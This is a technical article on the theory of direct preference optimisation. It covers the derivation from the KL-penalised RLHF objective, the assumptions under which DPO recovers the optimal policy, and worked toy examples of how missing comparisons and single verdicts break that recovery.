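# Does direct preference optimisation recover the optimal policy? Theory and toy-setting tests

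## Reward maximisation, preference data and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the recorded judgements, using the kind of loss that trains an ordinary classifier. According to the 2023 derivation, both methods lead to the same model.

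Developers still rely on DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) puts it in the middle of the standard open recipe of 2024. Recipes have diverged since then, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, used DPO as a late training stage for open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. If the derivation holds for such models, a developer who picks DPO gets the result of RLHF with less work. Otherwise, the developer may be training towards a different model without knowing it.

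Teaching texts disagree about whether DPO recovers the optimal policy. In the RLHF textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert writes that DPO "is generating an optimal solution to the RLHF objective", given the data and the strength of the penalty. In the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write that "DPO and RLHF are not equivalent". Both texts contain the same algebra, so we go through it first.

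### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives π(y|x). Preference training starts from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model already trained to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

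The reward r(x,y) is a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. Nobody observes it. What developers have is comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, and a verdict on which is better from a human labeller or, often now, from another language model. Getting from verdicts to rewards takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

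P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Zeng and colleagues give one way to derive this formula, which is to assume that a labeller perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly. Such labellers make most of their mistakes when two responses are close in quality.

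The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities. The scale of the rewards is fixed, because a difference of 1 always means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

The example used from here on has one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. This is a bandit problem, meaning a one-step choice from a list of actions, each with a reward. The reference policy gives higher probabilities to responses with lower rewards, and its average reward is 0.7. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers C to A in 88% of comparisons, B to A in 73%, and C to B in 73%.

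### The two stages of RLHF

Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a network r_φ with parameters φ, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write y_w for the response that won a comparison and y_l for the one that lost. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) ),

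which amounts to choosing the rewards that make the recorded verdicts most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over responses that the policy π produces. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over those same responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. It sets no fixed limit on the divergence, so how far the best policy moves also depends on how much reward it can gain by moving.

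Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy would move away from such responses. Second, the penalty preserves variety, whereas plain maximisation would settle on a single high-scoring answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, connects the two reasons by explaining that, without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a few responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

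This second stage requires most of the labour. According to Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, the model must repeatedly generate new responses during training, and engineers must keep the divergence stable, tune several sensitive settings and watch for policies that exploit the reward model.

### The policy that maximises penalised reward

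The second stage has an exact solution on paper. Fix one prompt, and let π range over all possible policies. Both terms of J are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ].

The inner denominator is almost a policy. It gives each response a number that is never negative, but these numbers do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x), the partition function, and divide by it:

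Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

With π* in place of the denominator, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts β times the policy's KL divergence from π*. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So π* is the unique maximiser, called the regularised optimum. Any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π*. The formula for π* is older than DPO; Rafailov and colleagues credit reinforcement learning work going back at least to 2007.

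The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example at β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They turn 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z ≈ 2.79. Dividing by Z gives about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The table shows the same calculation for other values of β, with a last column for a policy that ignores the penalty.

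| | Reward | π_ref | π* at β = 5 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| KL from π_ref | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 1.61 |

A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.03 at β = 1. Response B's reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7, but its probability still falls from 0.30 to 0.29 at β = 1, and nearly halves at β = 0.5. A fall in the probability of a fairly good response is therefore not, by itself, a sign that training has gone wrong.

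The values of β in the table are also high by the standards of actual training. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for online DPO, a variant that collects comparisons between responses sampled during training. At that β, if rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward difference of 1 (a 73% preference) multiplies the odds between two responses by e^10, or about 22,000. In the three-response example, C would get more than 99.99% of the probability.

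### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π* does not by itself replace reinforcement learning, because it requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response. The Apertus models have a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹¹ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

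r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is still there, but it now stands alone in a term that depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the term cancels:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

Put the right-hand side into σ and the result is the probability of each verdict, written entirely in terms of π* and π_ref. What remains is to put a trainable policy π_θ, a language model with parameters θ, where π* stood, and to choose θ so that the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

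L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

where the average runs over the comparisons. Computing it takes four numbers per comparison: the log-probability of each response under each of the two models.

This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with r_φ(x,y) replaced by the implicit reward, β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Any policy has an implicit reward relative to a given reference policy and β, which is what the 2023 paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", means. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy, even if it is still improbable.

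In the example, π_θ equals π_ref before training, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted chance of each verdict is 50%. At π* with β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 1.03. The differences between them match the true differences, so the predicted preferences are the true 73%, 73% and 88%. The absolute levels are not recovered. Because each prompt has its own constant log Z, implicit rewards can't be meaningfully compared across prompts.

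Each comparison pushes the policy to raise the log-probability of the winning response relative to that of the losing one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the loser's by more. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the push is proportional to the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the opposite outcome. For the pair A and C, this probability starts at 0.5. At π* it is 0.12 when C wins and 0.88 when A wins. Since C wins 88% of the time and A wins 12%, the pushes in the two directions are equal on average (0.88 × 0.12 against 0.12 × 0.88), and the policy stays where it is. This balance requires the data to include occasional wins for A.

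It also depends on averages, and a finite set of comparisons may not have the right ones. Theorists therefore mostly study the population loss, which is the loss with unlimited data and so no sampling error. Even this loss does not fall to zero. Its minimum for the pair A and C is about 0.37, because the verdict goes the other way 12% of the time and so is not fully predictable. Unlimited data also does not help with responses that never appear in any comparison, since the loss contains no term for them. The coverage of the data is how well the compared responses include those that the trained policy could produce.

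Zeng and colleagues object to the last step, from π* to π_θ. The formula for π* comes from optimising over all policies, but training searches only the policies that a particular network can express, and the loss no longer requires the policy to be optimal for some fitted reward. A claim that the loss's minimiser is still π* therefore needs a proof with its own assumptions.

Practice can depart from the derivation earlier than that. Xu and colleagues began training their 70-billion-parameter model with length-normalised DPO on a fixed dataset, with β = 25. Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so a 250-token response gets an effective β of 0.1 and a 50-token response gets 0.5. The algebra above requires the same β for both responses in a pair. The preference labels were also not sampled from a Bradley–Terry model. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues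 took the response that a judge model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. The recipe may still be a good one, but the 2023 derivation, as it stands, does not establish what policy it produces.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

Writers on DPO use the phrase "optimal policy" for at least three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The regularised optimum, π* in the formula, is the policy that maximises J among all policies. In the example with β = 1, J(π*) = 1.03.

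The best policy in the class is the one that scores highest on the same objective among the policies that the model's parameters can express. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) write π* for the optimal policy overall and define a separate "oracle value" for the best policy in the class. Suppose the model in the example can shift probability between A and the other two responses but must keep the ratio of B to C at 3 to 2. It then cannot express π*. At β = 1, the best policy it can express is about (0.20, 0.48, 0.32), which scores 0.93. This is a case of misspecification, in which the truth lies outside what the model can represent. Gopalan and colleagues argue that this is the normal case for language models, which have far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompt and response.

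The unpenalised maximiser always chooses the response with the highest reward, which here is C. Its reward is 2, but its divergence from the reference policy is 1.61, so at β = 1 it scores only 0.39 on the penalised objective. That is worse than the 0.70 of the reference policy, which has had no preference training. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches this policy, provided that π_ref gives the best response some probability, but the two differ at any fixed β.

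Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO exactly recovers the optimal policy, by which they mean π*, the optimum of the KL-penalised problem for the chosen β and π_ref. At β = 1, π* has an average reward of only 1.35 out of a possible 2, so a model with a lower reward than another could be closer to π*.

Benchmark results are even less relevant to the claim. Xu and colleagues report that preference training raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. These gains are substantial and useful to developers, but DPO could have produced similar gains by reaching any of a great many policies better than the one it started from. Checking whether it reached π* requires knowing the true rewards and computing π* from them.

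## The proof that DPO recovers the optimal policy, and what it assumes

DPO recovers the optimal policy if the DPO loss has its minimum at π* and nowhere else. For any prompt in the training data, this is the case under six assumptions:

- The verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward r.
- The policy class, meaning the set of policies that the model's parameters can express, contains π*.
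- The comparisons connect all the responses, so that a chain of compared pairs leads from any response to any other.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- The data are unlimited, so that training works with the population loss.
- Training reaches the lowest value that the loss can take.

The DPO policy is then π* for that reward, with the β and π_ref that appear in the loss.

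Published versions of the result state different assumptions from this list. Shi and colleagues prove it for a policy class that contains π* and for exact optimisation with infinite data. They make no separate assumption about connected comparisons because they sample both responses in a pair from the reference policy, so any two responses it can produce will eventually be compared. Gopalan and colleagues sample pairs in the same way but use a tabular policy class, which has a separate adjustable number for every combination of prompt and response and can therefore express π* whatever the rewards are.

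*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that any policy π_θ is the regularised optimum for its own implicit reward. This is true throughout training, including at the start, so even a model with no preference training is optimal in this sense. Proving that DPO recovers the optimal policy for the reward behind the verdicts is much harder, because it requires showing that the implicit reward ends up matching that reward.

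### The loss is lowest at the true log-odds

Start with a single pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, where y₁ wins with probability p. Write f(y) for the implicit reward, β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The policy's predicted log-odds for the pair are z = f(y₁) − f(y₂), and with unlimited data the pair contributes

ℓ(z) = −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

to the loss. The slope of ℓ is σ(z) − p, which is negative while the predicted probability is too low and positive once it is too high. So ℓ has a single minimum, where σ(z) = p, or equivalently where z equals the true log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ).

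For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, p is 0.731. The loss is 0.69 at z = 0, falls to 0.58 at z = 1 and rises to 0.86 at z = 3, so a policy that overestimates the probability that the better response is preferred can have a higher loss than one that puts it at 50%.

The same holds for all pairs together. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a predictor minimises the population loss if and only if it equals the true log-odds, except possibly on pairs that come up with probability zero. Their lemma covers predictors that can assign any number to any pair, whereas a policy's predictions must all come from one set of implicit rewards. But π* gives the true log-odds for every pair, as the derivation of the DPO loss showed. If the policy class contains π*, then π* minimises every pair's term at once, and any policy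 with the same total loss must also match the true log-odds of every compared pair.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the same fact in terms of distance. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the member of the Bradley–Terry family closest in KL divergence to the preferences in the data. If those preferences already belong to the family, the fitted model matches them exactly.

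Matching the log-odds is much more demanding than picking the likelier winner. In the running example at β = 1, the policy (0.46, 0.31, 0.23) for A, B and C has implicit rewards that rise by only 0.1 from A to B and from B to C, but they are in the right order, so it picks the likelier winner in every pair. If the three pairs are equally common, it agrees with 78% of verdicts, which is the highest accuracy possible and the same as that of π*, at (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Wills and colleagues call this measure contextual preference accuracy and show that every unrestricted minimiser of the loss also maximises it. But a policy can maximise it without minimising the loss, so even perfect accuracy on new verdicts would not show that a model had reached π*.

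### From log-odds to rewards

Since Bradley–Terry log-odds are reward differences, every compared pair satisfies, at the minimum of the loss,

f(y₁) − f(y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

Rearranging gives f(y₁) − r(y₁) = f(y₂) − r(y₂), so the gap between implicit and true reward is the same for both responses. If labellers also compare y₂ with y₃, then y₃ has the same gap, and so on along any chain of comparisons. When chains link all the responses to a prompt, they all share the same gap c, so f(y) = r(y) + c.

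Statisticians worked out the role of these chains long before DPO. They draw a graph with the items as points and join two points with a line if anyone has compared them. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, which Rafailov and colleagues cite for this part of the theory, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note that if the graph is in separate pieces, no amount of data can rank an item in one piece against an item in another. Each piece has its own unknown constant. If the graph is connected, there is only one unknown constant. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) state that, for a connected graph with a fixed number of items, the estimated reward differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons on every line grows without limit.

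With finite data, a connected drawing is not enough, because an undefeated item, for example, gets an infinite score. The exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957, is that however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it with arrows from winners to losers: following the arrows must lead from any item to any other. A connected drawing guarantees this when data are unlimited, because the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards gives each response a nonzero chance of winning, so every compared pair eventually has arrows in both directions.

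All of this applies to one prompt at a time. Comparing two answers to one prompt does not link them to the answers to another prompt.

### Why the unknown constant does no harm

The verdicts can't determine c, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. Rafailov and colleagues show this by sorting reward functions into equivalence classes, where two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) and (−1, 0, 1) all belong to the same class. They then prove two lemmas. The first is that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, as the Bradley–Terry formula already showed. The second is that equivalent rewards give the same regularised optimum π*, because adding a constant to the rewards for a prompt multiplies every π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) by the same factor, which cancels when the results are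 rescaled to sum to 1.

It remains to check that DPO can represent every class, since an implicit reward cannot be just any function. It has to come from a policy whose probabilities sum to 1, which means that

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( f(x,y)/β ) = 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every equivalence class contains exactly one reward that meets this condition, provided that π_ref is positive for every response. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives that reward.

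At the minimum, f = r + c. The probabilities must sum to 1, so c must be −β log Z(x). Therefore π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). This is π*, which completes the proof.

Rafailov and colleagues' theorem about equivalence classes covers only this last part. It guarantees that training a policy in place of a reward model can still represent every equivalence class of rewards, if the policy can be any distribution over responses. The theorem does not involve the data, so it cannot show by itself that training on a given set of comparisons finds the right class.

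### The convexity argument

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, take a different route to part of the result. They write the gradient of the population loss as an average over unlabelled pairs (y, y′):

∇L = −E[ ( σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(f(y) − f(y′)) ) · ( ∇f(y) − ∇f(y′) ) ].

The first factor is the true probability that y wins minus the predicted probability. If f = r + c, this factor is zero for every pair, so the gradient is zero. The loss is convex in f because −log σ is convex and f(y) − f(y′) is linear in f. A point where the gradient of a convex function is zero is a global minimum, so π* minimises the DPO loss.

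Kim and colleagues do not claim that this proposition is new, but it holds for any distribution of pairs, whether or not the pairs connect the responses. However, it shows only that π* is one of the minimisers, and the argument about chains is needed to exclude the others.

Convexity in f also helps only partly with training. In a tabular softmax policy, which exponentiates a list of scores and rescales them into probabilities, the rescaling term cancels from f(y) − f(y′), so the loss is convex in the scores too. Gradient descent with a suitable step size therefore can't settle at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. In a neural network, f depends on the parameters in a more complicated way and this guarantee no longer holds, so the theorem has to assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

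### The recovery worked through

In the running example, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β is 1. Suppose that we know nothing about the rewards and see only the long-run verdicts: B beats A with probability 0.731, C beats B with probability 0.731, and C beats A with probability 0.881. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 2. At the minimum of the loss, each implicit reward difference equals the corresponding log-odds, so the ratio of two responses' probabilities is their ratio under π_ref times e raised to the log-odds:

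π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5) × e¹ ≈ 1.631

π(C)/π(B) = (0.2/0.3) × e¹ ≈ 1.812

π(C)/π(A) = (0.2/0.5) × e² ≈ 2.956

The three probabilities sum to 1, so π(A) = 1 / (1 + 1.631 + 2.956) ≈ 0.179. The other two are 0.292 and 0.529. These values match π* in the earlier table, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), and the calculation used neither the rewards nor Z. The same verdicts also give π* for other values of β. At β = 0.5, the exponents double to 2, 2 and 4, and the result is (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), which also matches the table.

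The third ratio is the product of the first two, so a dataset with only A–B and B–C comparisons has the same minimiser. DPO then predicts that C beats A 88% of the time, although the dataset contains no comparisons between them. The Bradley–Terry assumption justifies this prediction because it implies that log-odds add along a chain. In general, n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and n − 1 of them are enough if they connect all the responses. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 film-review openings and used all six pairs, though three would have been enough to connect the four.

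The recovered policy depends on how noisy the labellers are. Suppose a less careful group has the same rewards but produces log-odds half as large, so that B beats A only 62% of the time and C beats A 73% of the time. DPO at β = 1 then returns about (0.33, 0.32, 0.35). This is π* for the original rewards at β = 2, because multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged, as noted in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. The theorem still holds for this group, but with the reward defined by the group's own log-odds. Developers who switch to noisier labellers and keep β fixed therefore train towards a policy closer to the reference.

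### How often each pair appears

In the form of the population loss that Gopalan and colleagues study, the number of comparisons of each pair weights that pair's term. Changing the weights changes the loss but not the policy that minimises it. In the example, the lowest possible loss is 0.51 if the three pairs are equally common, and 0.58 if 98% of comparisons are between A and B and each of the other pairs gets 1%. Both minima occur at (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), because π* minimises each of the three terms separately and therefore any weighted sum of them. A pair can even have weight zero, as A and C did above, if the remaining pairs still connect the responses.

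This independence from sampling is convenient for developers, who would otherwise have to work out the right mix of comparisons in advance. But it requires a single policy that minimises every term. When no available policy does, the weights determine which pairs the trained policy fits well and which it fits badly. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call this independence fragile because it relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

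The table lists where the proof uses each assumption and what goes wrong without it.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model | Log-odds equal reward differences and add up along chains | No single reward fits every pair |
| The policy class contains π* | One available policy matches all the log-odds at once | DPO can miss even the best policy in the class |
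| Comparisons connect all responses | The gap between implicit and true reward is the same for every response | Many different policies tie for the lowest loss |
| π_ref is positive for every response | Every equivalence class contains an implicit reward | A response with zero reference probability is out of reach |
| Data are unlimited | Observed win rates equal the true probabilities | Sampling error, or infinite scores when one side always wins |
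| Training reaches the lowest possible loss | Only the exact minimum matches the true log-odds | Training can stop at some other policy |

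## When the comparisons leave out responses or record only one verdict

A preference dataset leaves out almost every response that a language model could give, and it usually records one verdict per pair. But the recovery proof requires a chain of comparisons linking all the responses, and enough verdicts on each pair to show how often each side wins. If the chain is broken, π* is only one of many policies that minimise the DPO loss. If every verdict on a pair goes the same way, π* does not minimise the loss.

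### Many policies with the same loss

Suppose labellers in the running example compare only A and B, as many times as we like. B wins 73% of the time, so at β = 1 the loss is lowest when π(B)/π(A) is 1.63. The loss has no term for C, so C can have any probability below 1, provided that A and B share the rest in that ratio. The table lists four policies that reach the minimum. The last column shows their scores if C's reward were −10 instead of 2.

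| Policy | A | B | C | J if C's reward is 2 | J if C's reward is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* for the true rewards | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.03 | −5.3 |
| Gradient descent from π_ref, one logit per response | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.6 |
| Nearly always C | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.45 | −11.4 |
| Almost never C | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

The comparisons between A and B look the same whether C is the best response or a terrible one, so the dataset gives no evidence for one row over another.

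Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used this freedom to show a difference between DPO and two-stage RLHF. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF's second stage. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on it, but that RLHF cannot produce all the policies that minimise this loss.

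The first half of the proof shows that every RLHF solution is also a DPO solution. An RLHF solution is the regularised optimum for a reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible. The implicit reward of that policy equals the fitted reward up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then be a reward model that fits the comparisons better.

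The second half is a counterexample with three responses and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. So (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, although it gives 90% of the probability to y₃, which is not in the dataset and which the reference policy never produces. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its regularised optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the probability of y₃ at zero.

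The strict separation between DPO and RLHF depends on the reference policy giving y₃ zero probability. If it gives y₃ a probability of 0.01 instead, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) still minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF can now get arbitrarily close to it, since a reward model that scores y₃ very high and y₂ very low also fits the single comparison. More generally, any policy is the regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, so the two methods have the same set of solutions when π_ref is positive everywhere, unless something restricts the reward model. Language models normally meet this positivity condition because softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the non-uniqueness remains but applies to both DPO and RLHF.

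DPO and RLHF can return different policies even when the data record more than one verdict. If y₁ wins 73% of many comparisons and the reference probability of y₃ is zero, DPO at β = 1 can return (0.07, 0.03, 0.90), while RLHF returns (0.73, 0.27, 0).

### Where gradient descent ends up

Training may not find a bad policy even if that policy minimises the loss. In a tabular softmax policy, each response has its own score, or logit, and the loss for a pair depends only on the difference between its two logits. Gradient descent therefore never changes the logit of a response that appears in no comparison, and it raises one logit in a compared pair by as much as it lowers the other.

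In the running example, this takes the policy from π_ref to the second row of the table, where C's probability has risen from 0.2 to only 0.2004, while the optimal policy gives it 0.53. No set of verdicts on A and B could raise it above 0.205, because the sum of A's and B's logits is fixed, which sets a minimum on their combined weight. In the counterexample with y₃ at 0.01, gradient descent moves towards (1, 0, 0), which is far from (0.1, 0, 0.9). So with separate logits, the policy does not drift to unseen responses, but it does not recover the optimal policy either.

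Large drift occurs only when responses share parameters, as they do in every language model. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the logits are weighted sums of two features. The feature vectors of three responses are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the reference policy is uniform, and labellers compare only y₁ and y₂. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper swaps the two reward weights, which would make y₁ the best response and contradict its conclusion.) The labellers' log-odds in favour of y₂ are then 4.5. At β = 1, a policy that matches those log-odds must also put y₃'s logit 4.5 above y₂'s, because the three feature vectors are evenly spaced along a line. This raises y₃'s probability from 0.33 to 0.99, and both compared responses lose nearly all of theirs.

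Here DPO recovers π* with a comparison missing, but only because the true rewards are linear in the features, which makes the extrapolation correct. If the true reward of y₃ were −10, the same comparisons would produce the same policy, which would no longer be optimal. Shared parameters replace the missing comparisons with an assumption about how responses resemble one another, so the accuracy of DPO's policy depends on that assumption.

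In a test with 500 responses and no shared features, Song and colleagues found that the average probability of responses outside the data rose during DPO training, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Plain gradient descent on separate logits, starting from equal probabilities, can't produce that rise. It keeps the sum of the compared responses' logits fixed, so their total weight can only grow. Some other part of the set-up, perhaps the optimiser or the starting point, must be responsible.

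### One verdict per pair

Ordinary datasets also record only one verdict per pair. If a labeller who would choose B over A 73% of the time is asked once and picks B, the observed win rate is 100%. The loss for the pair is then −log σ(z), where z is B's implicit reward minus A's. This loss is 0.69 at z = 0, 0.13 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5. It keeps falling as z grows and never reaches a minimum, so the fitted reward gap has no limit.

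Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if y always beats y′, the reward gap is infinite and the regularised optimum gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of the penalty coefficient β. The data can look deterministic even when the true preferences are less extreme. For example, a response that wins 80% of the time will win all of its first three comparisons about half the time.

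β does still affect the path. The log-odds between the two responses change by z/β, so for a given z a larger β means less movement. With separate logits and a single pair, each further unit of z also takes about e times as much training as the unit before. A run that stops early will therefore leave a finite gap. But then the stopping time and the learning rate are doing the restraining, and the policy is no longer the optimum for the β that the developer chose.

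In principle, two-stage RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model trains on the same loss. Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the data. Underfitting keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

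Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They start from a general objective in which a response earns Ψ(p), where p is the probability that it beats another response and Ψ is any non-decreasing function, averaged over opponents from the data distribution. The policy still pays β times its KL divergence from π_ref. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds go to infinity as p approaches 1, however, so Azar and colleagues replace them with p itself. The loss becomes

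L_IPO(θ) = E[ ( log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )² ].

IPO trains the policy towards a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between the two log-ratios, instead of widening the gap indefinitely. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and one response that always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.52 at β = 5, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO pushes that probability towards 1 at all three values of β.

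But even with unlimited verdicts on all three pairs in the running example, IPO at β = 1 returns about (0.43, 0.31, 0.26) instead of π*, because it maximises the chance of winning and not the Bradley–Terry reward. IPO also does not solve the problem of missing comparisons. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimiser if the compared responses are exactly those that π_ref can produce. They also show that infinitely many policies minimise the loss when the reference policy is uniform over three responses but only two are compared. The missing response has a reference probability of one third in that example, so the minimiser can be non-unique even when no response has a reference probability of zero.

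### Missing comparisons and single verdicts together

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes all the minimisers when both problems occur at once. It assumes that each response appears in only one pair, each pair has one verdict, and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Then, for any β, a policy approaches the minimum of the DPO loss exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps a positive probability.

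This requirement is very weak. A policy could meet it by giving the preferred responses a millionth of the probability in total and putting the rest on text that appears nowhere in the dataset. Fisch and colleagues write that β can limit the speed of training but "cannot alter the final destination". They argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because real datasets have one or a few verdicts per pair and the policies have billions of parameters.

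The result describes the minimisers of the loss, and the parameterisation affects which one training reaches. If each response has its own parameter, as the paper assumes, gradient descent from π_ref raises the logit of every winner and leaves those of unseen responses unchanged, so probability moves to the winners. Here too, training can reach the worst minimisers only if responses share parameters, as in the models of likelihood displacement discussed under "Toy models of training: why preferred responses can lose probability".

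### How much coverage DPO needs

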